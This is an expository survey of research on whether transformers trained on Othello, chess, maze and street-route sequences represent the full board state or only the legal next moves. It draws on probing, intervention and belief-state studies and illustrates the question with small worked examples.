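# Do game-playing and maze-solving sequence models encode the legal next moves or the full state?

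## Othello, chess and maze models, and what they might encode

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that continues lists of moves from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on millions of game records, each listing only the squares where the players placed their discs, in order. They did not give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. Given the first part of a game that was not in its training data, it ranked a legal move first almost every time. In the version trained on randomly chosen moves, the top choice was illegal in about one case in ten thousand.

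Whether a move is legal in Othello depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, but the list of moves given to the network doesn't include them. The network may compute the whole position, square by square, or only which squares the player can use next, representing only as much of the position as that requires. The same question applies to networks trained on chess games, mazes and street routes. It bears on a wider dispute about whether training language models on prediction alone can produce a *world model*, an internal representation of the process behind the data, or only a long list of surface correlations.

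This line of research began with *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021), which found that a language model trained on move lists could track pieces and name legal moves. Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside an Othello model. More recent results in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) suggest that models group together positions that differ on the board but allow the same next moves, which raises doubt about how much of the board they encode.

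### The rules of Othello

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. A player may place a disc only where it *outflanks* at least one opposing disc, meaning that the new disc and another of the same colour enclose an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs. The player then flips every enclosed disc. A player with no legal move forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

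A short sample game in World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello* shows how much a list of moves leaves out. White starts with discs on D4 and E5, and Black with discs on E4 and D5. Black plays C4. The white disc on D4 is now between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black. White answers with C3, which encloses D4 on the diagonal running to E5, and D4 turns white again. The record of the game so far is "C4, C3", which includes neither of D4's colour changes.

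Black can now play C2, D3, E6 or F5. D3 is on that list only because D4 is white, with a black disc behind it on D5. If D4 were black, D3 would be illegal, while B2 and F6 would become legal. (Li and colleagues start from the mirror image of this layout, so the opening moves in their examples have other names.)

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) breaks legality into three conditions: the square must be empty, the new disc must outflank at least one opposing disc, and it must be that player's turn. A square outside the centre is empty if it does not appear in the move list. Counting the moves mostly shows whose turn it is, although Othello-GPT's records omit forfeited turns, which upsets the count. Outflanking is the hardest condition to check because it depends on the discs' colours, and a disc's colour depends on every flip since it was placed.

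### From games and mazes to token sequences

Language models work on *tokens*, items from a fixed vocabulary. The choice of vocabulary determines what information a model is given and what it has to infer. Othello-GPT has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and a game is a sequence of at most 60 of them. The tokens start out as arbitrary labels, with nothing to mark C4 and C5, for example, as neighbours.

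For chess, Toshniwal and colleagues write each move as a starting square and a destination, so e2e4 becomes the tokens e2 and e4. The notation does not name the piece. Suppose a white bishop stands on f1, the game record ends with the token f1, and the model must predict the destination. If it predicts g1, it probably has not tracked that the piece is a bishop, since bishops move only diagonally. If it predicts g2, it may not have tracked the white pawn there. The full state in chess also includes more than the placement of the pieces. Castling depends on whether the king and rook have moved before, en passant captures depend on the last move, and some drawing rules depend on move counters, so two games can have the same pieces on the same squares but differ in what the rules allow.

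Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, give each cell of a maze grid its own token, such as (1,3), and write out each maze in four parts: a list, in random order, of all pairs of neighbouring cells with an open passage between them, the starting cell, the target cell, and the shortest path between those two cells, cell by cell. At test time the model receives the first three parts and has to produce the path. For street navigation, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences that give an origin, a destination and then compass directions, but don't include the street map.

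Othello, chess and maze models are all trained the same way. At each point in a sequence, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log p(\text{actual next token})$, a formula that doesn't include the board, the rules or the map.

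When the training games consist of random legal moves, the ideal output gives each legal move the same probability and illegal moves none. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Othello-GPT as learning this distribution, though it does so only approximately. Cao and colleagues measured the probability that the model gives to illegal moves, a stricter test than checking its top choice. They found that this probability was low for most of the game but rose to about 7 per cent by move 58.

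### Layers, attention and the residual stream

Othello-GPT and the other models here are *transformers*, the architecture behind current language models. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a series of additions to a running vector. The model first looks up a vector for each token in the sequence; in Othello-GPT it has 512 numbers. This vector, one for each position in the sequence, is the *residual stream*. A stack of layers then updates it (Othello-GPT has eight), and each layer does two things:

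$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The first term added, *attention*, is the only way information moves between positions. Each of several attention heads computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted sum of their vectors, transforms it and adds the result to the current vector. In Othello, this lets the vector at the latest move reflect all the moves before it. The second term comes from a *feed-forward block*, which works on one position at a time. Its individual units, or neurons, respond to particular patterns in the vector by adding to it. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final vector into one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

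After training, the model's weights are the same for every game, so anything it has learned about the rules of Othello must be stored in them. The vectors, also called *activations*, differ for each game. If the model encodes the current position, it does so in the activations, so researchers look for it there.

### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the position from a model's activations. To build one for the square D4, a researcher runs the model on many games and, at each move, stores the residual-stream vector with the true content of D4 (black, white or empty). The researcher then trains the classifier on most of these pairs and tests it on the rest. Using one probe for each square gives a prediction of the whole board. The model itself does not change.

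The simplest probes are linear. They compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector for each possible answer and pick the answer with the highest sum. When a linear probe succeeds, the information must be present in a fairly accessible form. Success with a more powerful probe is harder to interpret. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that a flexible enough probe could work out the board itself from activations that hold only a compressed copy of the move list, so its success wouldn't show that the model represents the board.

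Even a good linear probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports a criterion from recent philosophical work, under which an internal feature represents something only if it also plays a causal role in the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Researchers test for that role with an *intervention*. They edit the activations to change the probe's reading of some property, let the rest of the computation run, and check whether the output changes as the edit predicts. In the sample game, one would change the vector until the probe for D4 outputs black instead of white. If the model computes its moves from that part of the vector, D3 should become less probable, and B2 and F6 more probable. If the output doesn't change, the model was not using the information the probe found, at least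 not in that form.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the evidence on Othello-GPT in the same order. The model predicts legal moves, a probe decodes the board, and editing the decoded board changes the predicted moves.

### Three candidate answers

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a game by a starting board and two functions, which make the alternatives easy to state. An *update rule* takes a board and a move and returns the next board, with the flips carried out. A *validation rule* takes a board and returns the set of legal moves. Most programmers would write an Othello program that applies the update rule once per move and the validation rule at the end, so it computes the board from the move history and then the legal moves from the board. Training on random games scores the model only on the legal moves.

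According to the *full-state answer*, the model encodes the complete position. In Othello, this means the colour of every square and whose turn it is, including discs whose colour doesn't affect the current legal moves.

On the *legal-move answer*, the model mainly encodes the set of legal moves. After C4 and C3, for example, it would encode that Black can play C2, D3, E6 or F5. Psychologists use the term *affordances* for the actions a situation makes available to an agent, and legal moves are the affordances of a board game. Such a model would represent two different boards similarly if they had the same legal moves. It would still have to use the disc colours, since legality depends on them, but it might process them one line of squares at a time without representing the whole board.

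An intermediate position, which could be called the *stepping-stone answer*, is that the model computes the board, but only as a means to the legal moves. Singh and colleagues summarise earlier work on Othello-GPT as a two-step procedure in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict moves. On this view, as on the full-state answer, probes should find a board, and editing it should change the moves. But a board used only to find legal moves can be wrong wherever the error does not affect legality. It can also fade from the later layers after the model has used it, and it may be of little help when the model is retrained for another task, such as counting the black discs.

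The training objective alone is not enough to tell whether a model encodes the legal moves or the full state. Beckmann and Queloz describe features as distinctions that a model learns to draw because they reduce its prediction error. Encoding the legal moves can reduce that error, but so can tracking the other discs, since a disc that is irrelevant now may determine what is legal three moves later. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that we can infer little from the objective about how a model meets it.

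The answer can also differ between layers of the same model. For example, a model could encode the board in its middle layers and little besides the legal moves in its last. The scores for the next move are a linear function of the final vector, so if a model separates legal from illegal moves at all, the last layer must encode the legal-move set in a linearly readable form. It is uncertain whether that layer encodes anything more, and what the earlier layers encode.

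Training data matters too. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. Strong players never choose many of the legal moves, so a model trained to predict their games benefits less from distinguishing bad legal moves from illegal ones, and more from learning whatever predicts good play. The two datasets differ enormously in size as well as style, so it is hard to say which is responsible when the resulting models behave differently.

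### Hidden states and written-out mazes

The domains also differ in what a model has to infer. In Othello, and in chess when the input is a move list, the input gives only the moves, so the model has to reconstruct the board from their cumulative effect. If a probe recovers the colour of the piece on D4, some part of the system must have done that reconstruction. The street models also have to infer a hidden state, but they have to learn the map as well, from many separate rides, and then track their position on it from a string of compass directions.

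In the maze experiments, the prompt lists the maze's connections, such as the one between (1,3) and (0,3), so the model does not have to infer the layout. Finding the layout in the activations therefore shows that the model has gathered and organised information it was given, which is a weaker result than inferring a hidden board. The result is still informative because the connections arrive in random order, and a model could in principle look each one up by attention when the path reaches it, without gathering them first.

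A maze model, by contrast, needs more than the legal next steps. The legal steps from a cell are the open passages around it, which don't show which one leads to the target. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) used mazes without loops, where a wrong turn at a fork can only end in backtracking, and their models had to produce the one correct path. They define a world model as any representation that preserves the structure of the environment as far as the task requires and has a causal role in the model's behaviour. By that definition, a maze solver needs to represent much of the layout beyond the neighbouring cells, whereas a model of random Othello games needs, at any single move, only enough of the board to determine the legal moves.

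## What predicting the next move requires a model to know

Three functions are enough to describe a game like Othello to a computer. The *state map* $\varphi$ takes a history of moves $h$ and returns the full state. The other two are the validation rule and update rule of *MetaOthello* under shorter names, the *legal-move function* $L$ and the *update function* $U$. If a player adds the move $a$ to the history $h$, then

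$$\varphi(ha) = U(\varphi(h), a).$$

With these functions we can sort histories into groups in three ways, from the finest grouping to the coarsest:

- Two histories have the *same full state* if $\varphi(h) = \varphi(h')$.
- They have the *same minimal state* if every continuation, of any length, that is legal after one is also legal after the other.
- They have the *same legal-move set* if $L(\varphi(h)) = L(\varphi(h'))$.

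Histories with the same full state have the same minimal state, because $L$ and $U$ give the same results for both from then on. Histories with the same minimal state have the same legal-move set, because a legal move is a legal continuation of length one. However, histories with the same legal-move set can have different minimal states, and histories with the same minimal state can have different full states.

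The idea of a minimal state comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages that Vafa and colleagues apply to sequence models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Suppose a machine reads a game move by move and rejects it at the first illegal move. If some continuation is legal after one history but illegal after another, the two histories must lead to different states, or the machine will make an error on one of them. If no such continuation exists, both histories can lead to the same state. The smallest machine that makes no errors therefore has exactly one state for each group of histories with the same legal continuations. The continuation that distinguishes two groups may be long, and Vafa and colleagues build their tests of world models around that fact.

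### A one-row board and a five-position walk

The three positions below use an Othello board with a single row of six squares, numbered from the left. X is to move, and a dot marks an empty square. The positions are invented, so they need not be reachable in real play.

| Position | X's legal moves | After X plays square 1 | O's legal replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = `.OOOX.` | 1 | `XXXXX.` | none |
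| Q = `.OXOX.` | 1 | `XXXOX.` | 6 |
| R = `.OOXX.` | 1 | `XXXXX.` | none |

In all three positions X can play square 1, because the new disc and another X enclose at least one O. X cannot play square 6 in any of them, because its only neighbour is X's own disc. Playing square 1 flips three discs in P and two in R, leaving only X's discs on the board, so neither player can move and the game ends. In Q, X already has a disc on square 3, so the move flips only square 2. The O on square 4 remains, and O can then play square 6, enclosing the X on square 5.

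The three boards have the same legal moves but two different minimal states. P and Q differ only on square 3, and that disc determines whether O will have a reply. P and R differ only on square 4, which doesn't affect any later move because X will own that square after the next turn either way. The difference would matter for other questions, such as who is ahead, since O leads by three discs to one in P but the players have two each in R.

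In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues use an even simpler world, a walk along a line of up to five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and the tokens are left, stay and right. With five positions, going left is illegal at position 1 and going right is illegal at position 5. All three moves are legal at positions 2, 3 and 4, so these positions share a legal-move set, but they allow different sequences of moves. The walker can take two steps left from 3 and 4 but not from 2, and two steps right from 2 and 3 but not from 4. The walk therefore has three legal-move sets but five minimal states, one for each full state. On the one-row board, the minimal state is coarser than the full state.

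Predicting a legal move can require far less information than tracking the minimal state. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a column is legal while it has room. The state is the number of discs in each column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the history and gives every column a probability of one in seven predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states. For one pair of boards with the same legal next moves, they count about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves that are legal from both, although the shortest sequence that is legal from only one of them has four moves.

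### What the loss rewards at a single position

Let $q(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the next move in the training data is $a$, given the history $h$, and let $p(a \mid h)$ be the model's prediction. The average loss at that point is

$$-\sum_a q(a \mid h)\,\log p(a \mid h),$$

and it is smallest when $p = q$. If the players choose at random, the best prediction therefore gives each of the $|L|$ legal moves a probability of $1/|L|$, and the lowest possible loss is $\log |L|$. With four legal moves, as in the sample game after C4 and C3, that comes to about 1.39. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves but leaks 7 per cent to illegal ones pays only about 0.07 more.

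Under random play, then, the history affects the best prediction only through the set of legal moves. The best prediction for P, Q and R is square 1 with certainty, and for positions 2, 3 and 4 of the walk it gives each legal move a probability of one third. A model therefore can't lower its loss at that point by telling P, Q and R apart, or by telling positions 2, 3 and 4 apart.

With expert play, $q$ also depends on which moves are good. Suppose that all walkers head for position 3 and stay there. The best prediction is then "right" at position 2, "stay" at position 3 and "left" at position 4, so a model has to distinguish three positions that have the same legal moves. In Othello, strong players value corners because the opponent can never enclose a corner disc. Playing square 1 in Q lets O take the end of the row, so a strong player might well choose a different move if X had one. In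 P the same move has no such drawback. Information about the opponent's next options therefore helps to predict an expert's current move.

But expert data doesn't always bring a model closer to the full state. The walker at position 2 who heads for position 3 never goes left, so the best prediction for that legal move is a probability of zero, the same as for an illegal one. A model of such walkers could predict perfectly without representing where the line ends. It would distinguish two positions only if walkers behave differently in them.

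### Why the legal moves are not enough to find the next legal moves

A model that predicts well has to find the legal moves after every history, which is a much stronger requirement than finding them after one. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the legal moves after every legal history, then the complete sequences it can generate are exactly the legal ones. It then allows the same continuations after two histories exactly when both lead to the same minimal state. The proof doesn't show where the model keeps the information it needs for this.

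The model can't keep only the set of legal moves, because that set and the move played don't always determine the next set. In both P and Q, the set is {1} and X plays square 1, but the next set is empty in P and {6} in Q. The same problem arises in the walk. The three middle positions have the same legal moves, but after a step left, another step left is illegal if the walker started at 2 and legal otherwise.

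The minimal state does not have this problem. If two histories allow the same continuations, adding the same legal move to each produces longer histories that also allow the same continuations. So the current minimal state and the move together determine the next minimal state, and each minimal state determines its legal moves. It is the coarsest grouping of histories with both properties. Any system that keeps only a summary of the history has to keep at least this much information.

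### Fixed memory and re-reading

A recurrent network is such a system. It reads one move at a time and keeps a memory $m$ of fixed size:

$$m_t = G(m_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad p_t = H(m_t).$$

Suppose a recurrent network's memory were the same after a history leading to P as after one leading to Q. If the network then reads square 1 in both cases, its memory and prediction will again be the same, so at least one prediction will be wrong. The same argument applies to any two histories with different minimal states. A recurrent network that predicts perfectly must therefore keep the minimal state in its memory, though it need not distinguish P from R. A network that predicts well but not perfectly can also ignore distinctions that rarely affect which moves are legal.

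The argument fails for a transformer. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer's memory grows with the sequence and that attention can look up any earlier token, so nothing forces the model to compress the past. On the walk, attention could weigh all earlier moves equally to recover the number of steps right minus the number of steps left, and adding one would give the current position. The model could repeat this count from scratch after every move, so the vector at one step would not have to contain anything that the next step needs.

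Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, describe a case in which a transformer can check legality without computing the full state. In STRIPS, a standard language for planning problems, a state is a set of true facts, such as "block B has nothing on top of it", and each action has a list of facts it requires, a list it makes true and a list it makes false. To tell whether an action is legal, one needs only the most recent earlier action that changed each required fact. They give every fact its own attention head, which finds that action and checks whether it made the fact false. They prove that a single layer of such heads, with the right weights, classifies every sequence of actions correctly without assembling all the facts into one summary.

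This method depends on each action having fixed effects. Chess nearly meets this condition. Apart from castling and en passant captures, the last move that started or ended on a square determines whether the square is occupied. Othello is much further from meeting it, because the discs that a move flips depend on the board at the time. To determine which discs a move to C3 flipped, a model needs the colours of the discs around C3 just before that move, and those depend on earlier flips. A transformer can still work out the colours from the whole history, but not just by finding the latest relevant move.

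Training may also fail to find a good method where one exists. Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained two transformers with conventional attention to classify actions as legal or illegal, mostly on sequences of up to 50 actions, and tested them on sequences up to four times as long. On the larger problems in five planning domains, both models classified every action correctly in at least 99 per cent of the training sequences, but in only 24 to 58 per cent of the test sequences. A transformer whose attention favours the most recent match did so in 96 to 99.9 per cent of the test sequences.

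To extract the facts from this last model, Núñez-Molina and colleagues added a test action for each fact. The action has no effect and is legal only when the fact is true. With these actions, the set of legal actions determines the full state, and the three groupings become identical. They note that without test actions, the transformer would only classify sequences as legal or illegal. Othello has no test actions, and no move available in P or R reveals the colour of square 4.

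### Why a transformer may store the state anyway

Above the first layer, attention reads the vectors the model has already computed at earlier positions rather than the raw moves. If the vector at move 20 contains the board, the model can use it at move 21 instead of working out the board again from the first move. Training can encourage this, because the losses at later moves also adjust the computation at move 20.

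Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the training signal for a feature at a given position into three parts. The *direct* part comes from predicting the next token. The *pre-cached* part comes from later predictions that read the feature through attention. The *shared* part comes from everything else, and it matters because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. If the weights learn to compute the colour of D4 for moves where D4 affects legality, they will tend to compute it at other moves too.

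They first tested this on small artificial tasks where a feature is useful only later in the sequence. Blocking the pre-cached signal made the early representation of the feature worse, as did using separate weights for the two halves of the sequence, and doing both made it worst. For Othello, they trained a model on random games, then repeated the same training run and measured how far each part of the signal moved the model towards its final representation of each square.

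| Part of the training signal | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and a positive number means the signal helped to build the representation. For squares that do not affect the current legal moves, the direct signal has no clear effect, as expected. The other two signals still help to build a representation of these squares, mostly through the shared weights, but the total effect is weaker than for squares that do affect the current legal moves. Rofin and colleagues suggest that this explains why Othello models represent the board at all and why that representation is fragile.

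Their division of squares doesn't separate the two kinds of difference in the one-row example. The disc on square 3, which distinguishes P from Q, is worth storing for later because it decides whether O has a reply. The disc on square 4, which distinguishes P from R, affects no later move, so storing it for later doesn't help. Only the shared weights could explain why a model would encode it, since the model may have learned to compute the colours of squares in general, including square 4.

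How much information transformers store for later use depends on the data. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) shows that a transformer can learn to store information specifically for later words on an artificial task. In ordinary text, the results fit better with the simpler explanation that features that help with the current word also help with later ones. Storing information specifically for later words became more important as the models grew.

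More direct evidence that transformers keep distinctions the next token does not need comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on sequences from random processes with hidden states. An observer who sees only the tokens can't always be sure of the hidden state, but can hold a probability for each possibility. This list of probabilities, $\eta$, is the observer's *belief state*. Each token $x$ has a matrix $T^{(x)}$, which gives the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from one hidden state to another. After seeing $x$, the observer updates as follows, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones:

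$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The denominator is the probability of seeing $x$ next. As *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) explains, a fixed matrix therefore turns any belief state into next-token probabilities, and different belief states can give the same probabilities. Shai and colleagues describe a process that repeats 0, 1 and then a random digit. An observer who has seen only "01" knows that the random digit comes next. An observer who has seen only "10" can't tell whether a fixed 0 or a fixed 1 is due. Both should predict 0 and 1 with equal probability, but only the first can be sure that the token after that will be 0.

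Shai and colleagues also studied a process with 36 belief states and many such coincidences. Using linear regression, they could recover the belief states from all the transformer's layers together, but not from the last layer alone. Distances between the recovered points closely matched distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$), but only loosely matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The transformer had kept information about the longer future but lost some of it by the last layer, where only the next token matters. The process is far simpler than Othello, so the result shows that next-token training can produce such a representation, but not how often it does.

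*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that for some data a model can predict the next token correctly even if the vector that feeds its output is not a sufficient summary of the past. The same is true of models that predict a fixed number of tokens ahead. Predicting two moves ahead would distinguish all the positions on the five-position walk, but the Connect-4 board with 1,000 rows can require predicting a thousand moves ahead.

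### Next-latent prediction

Teoh and colleagues change the training objective so that the transformer does have to form such a summary. They use "belief state" in a broader sense than Shai and colleagues. Let $x_1, \dots, x_T$ be the tokens. A quantity $b_t$ computed from the first $t$ of them is a belief state if, for every bounded function $f$ of the future tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_{t+1}, \dots, x_T) \mid b_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_{t+1}, \dots, x_T) \mid x_1, \dots, x_t].$$

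Seeing the history does not improve any forecast made from $b_t$. A belief state can also contain more information than forecasting requires. In a random Othello game, the minimal state, the full board and the entire list of moves are all belief states. The legal-move set is not, because it does not distinguish P from Q.

In *next-latent prediction*, a small second network receives only the transformer's final vector $z_t$ and the next token, and must predict the transformer's next vector $z_{t+1}$. Teoh and colleagues prove that $z_t$ must be a belief state if the transformer's output is exactly the true next-token distribution and the second network predicts $z_{t+1}$ exactly as well as any predictor with the whole history could.

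The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence, but the idea is easier to follow forwards. The vector $z_t$ determines the probabilities of the next token. Given that token, the second network computes $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$, and $z_{t+1}$ determines the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end. So $z_t$ must contain everything needed to predict the rest of the sequence. If it were the same for P and Q, the second network would predict the same next vector after square 1, and the transformer would then have to predict the same replies by O in both games. The argument about recurrent networks therefore also applies to a transformer trained this way.

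In practice the loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{vector}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first loss is the usual next-token loss. The second measures the distance between the predicted and actual next vectors, and the third compares the token probabilities each vector produces. The actual vector is a fixed target, which keeps the model from making prediction trivial by making its vectors all alike. The second network is no longer needed after training.

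Teoh and colleagues tested the method on random routes through Manhattan, using 91 million training sequences. They compared it with ordinary next-token training and multi-token training, in which the model predicts several tokens ahead.

| Measure | Next-token | Multi-token | Next-latent | True map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice is a legal turn | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% | 100% |
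| Same continuation after different routes to the same intersection | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Effective number of dimensions in the final vectors | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 | – |
| Valid routes when random detours replace 75% of choices | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 100% |

All the models choose legal turns every time, so that measure doesn't distinguish them. On the other measures, next-latent prediction does better than next-token training, and its vectors use about a third as many dimensions. The theorem explains at most part of this advantage, because multi-token training doesn't guarantee belief states, yet it handles detours equally well and is nearly as compact. The score of 0.71 for consistent continuations is also well short of 1. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to a model that meets both conditions perfectly.

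The other gains vary by task. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 33.1 per cent with next-token training to 54.8 per cent when the second network predicted one step ahead, and 58.7 per cent when it predicted eight. Multi-token training with eight steps reached 57.3 per cent. On a path-finding task where ordinary next-token training fails, next-latent prediction solved nearly every problem. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised the average score on standard tests from 58.82 per cent with ordinary training to 59.21 per cent at best, and made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token.

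An experiment by Teoh and colleagues bears on the difference between carrying a state and re-reading the history. They trained a two-layer transformer to track rearrangements of five objects over sequences of 12 steps, and it failed when tested on 36. They then gave the small second network the transformer's vector for the first token and had it update that vector step by step on its own. This network has fewer than half as many parameters as the transformer, but it stayed above 95 per cent accuracy over all 36 steps.

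Teoh and colleagues did not run the method on Othello or chess, and they did not examine which features the resulting vectors contain. Even a model that met both conditions of the theorem might not encode the full board. It would have to distinguish P from Q, but it could give P and R the same vector, and nobody could then recover the colour of square 4 from that vector.

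## Tests that can tell a legal-move representation from a full-state one

A representation of only the legal moves would be the same for positions P, Q and R, the three one-row boards above. A representation of the minimal state would differ only for Q, and one of the full state would be different for each position. A test can distinguish between these representations only if its result depends on how the model represents such positions. Most current tests check something more basic, whether a model has learned anything about the game beyond surface patterns.

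In the simplest test, the researcher gives the model the first part of a game and checks whether its top choice for the next move is legal. Li and colleagues report that an untrained network fails this next-token test 93 per cent of the time, so passing it in Othello takes some knowledge of the game. In other games it may take none. The Connect-4 model that gives every column the same probability passes almost every time without tracking the board. No score on this test can distinguish P, Q and R, because the right answer is the same in all three.

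### Probes and what they learn by themselves

A linear probe for one square turns the model's vector $x$ into three probabilities, for empty, black and white:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wx).$$

For Othello-GPT, $W$ holds three rows of 512 weights. A two-layer probe puts another step in between:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x)),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra step lets the probe respond to combinations of features, so it may compute something that the model did not.

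Researchers use *control tasks* to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In a language model, they give every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels from the activations. The model was not trained on these labels, so a high score means that the probe has memorised them. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the method, and *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites them for the point that powerful probes can learn the task themselves.

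Li and colleagues used a different control, a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. Linear probes on this network got 27 to 29 per cent of squares wrong, and two-layer probes 25 to 26 per cent. Always answering "empty" gets 47 per cent wrong, so even a random network preserves some information about the moves. On the model trained on random games, the error at the seventh layer was 22.2 per cent with a linear probe and 1.7 per cent with a two-layer probe. The probe's second layer reduced the error far more on the trained network, which suggests that training had produced most of what the probe found. This control doesn't fully answer Mitchell's objection that a probe could work out the board from a compressed move list, because a trained model might hold that list in a more usable form than a random one.

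The control has also given different results in different studies. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed a random network and got only 34 to 37 per cent of squares right, while Li and colleagues got more than 70 per cent. Always answering "empty" would get about 53 per cent right in Li and colleagues' data, so the lower figure probably reflects how the probe was set up rather than what the network contains.

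Garg proposes to read every probe score between two reference points. The *floor* is the best score obtainable from some simple information that the researcher names in advance, and the *ceiling* is the best score obtainable from the full input. What matters is how much of the gap the probe closes:

$$\text{share of the gap} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

In one of Garg's experiments, the raw score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, because the new data contained less information to find. The share of the gap still rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82.

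In Othello the highest possible accuracy is 100 per cent, because the move list determines the board. As a baseline, Nanda and colleagues predicted each square's content from what was most common there at the same move number in 60,000 games, which gives the right answer for 61.8 per cent of squares. Their best linear probe for black, white and empty scored 75 per cent, which closes only about a third of the gap between the baseline and 100 per cent. Their best probe overall, which labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's, scored 99.6 per cent and closes about 99 per cent of the gap.

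A board-reconstruction score can be misleading without a baseline. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) tried to reconstruct a chess board with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features. After the first layer, where linear probes recover almost nothing about the board, the reconstruction scored 0.01 out of 1. It scored 0.52 when pieces still on their starting squares also counted, because early in a game the move number alone is enough to predict most of the board. Where a linear probe did recover real information, its score dropped only from 0.99 to 0.98 when starting squares and empty squares no longer counted.

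### The missing baseline

None of these floors includes the legal moves, so beating them does not rule out a legal-move representation. The legal moves reveal a good deal about the board. If X can play square 1 on the one-row board, then square 1 is empty and square 2 holds an O. Suppose that P, Q and R are equally common and are the only positions with four discs in which X's one legal move is square 1. The best guess is then the board of P, which is right on every square of P and on five of the six squares in each of Q and R. A model that kept only the legal-move set and the move number could therefore support a board probe with 89 per cent accuracy.

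The same calculation for real Othello would need a classifier that predicts the contents of all 64 squares from the move number and 60 yes-or-no values showing whether each move is legal. If a probe on some layer did no better than this classifier, its success would not be evidence that the layer encodes more than the legal moves. If the probe did better, the layer would have to contain something else about the position.

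The extra information could be trivial, though, such as which squares are occupied. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy after the first layer's attention step. A fairer baseline would therefore also receive the list of occupied squares and have to guess only their colours. Garg suggests using a series of such baselines, each with more information than the last, when no single one is obviously right.

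A brief search of the literature found no study that has run the baseline with legal moves. Garg re-examines the claim that models represent the Othello board, but uses a baseline computed from the input text. The legal moves and occupied squares are unlikely to be enough to predict 99.6 per cent of the board, since the colours of many discs don't affect any current move. The best Othello probes are therefore fairly strong evidence against the strict legal-move answer, at least for the layers where they work. For weaker probes, or for games where the legal moves reveal more of the board, the comparison could change the conclusion.

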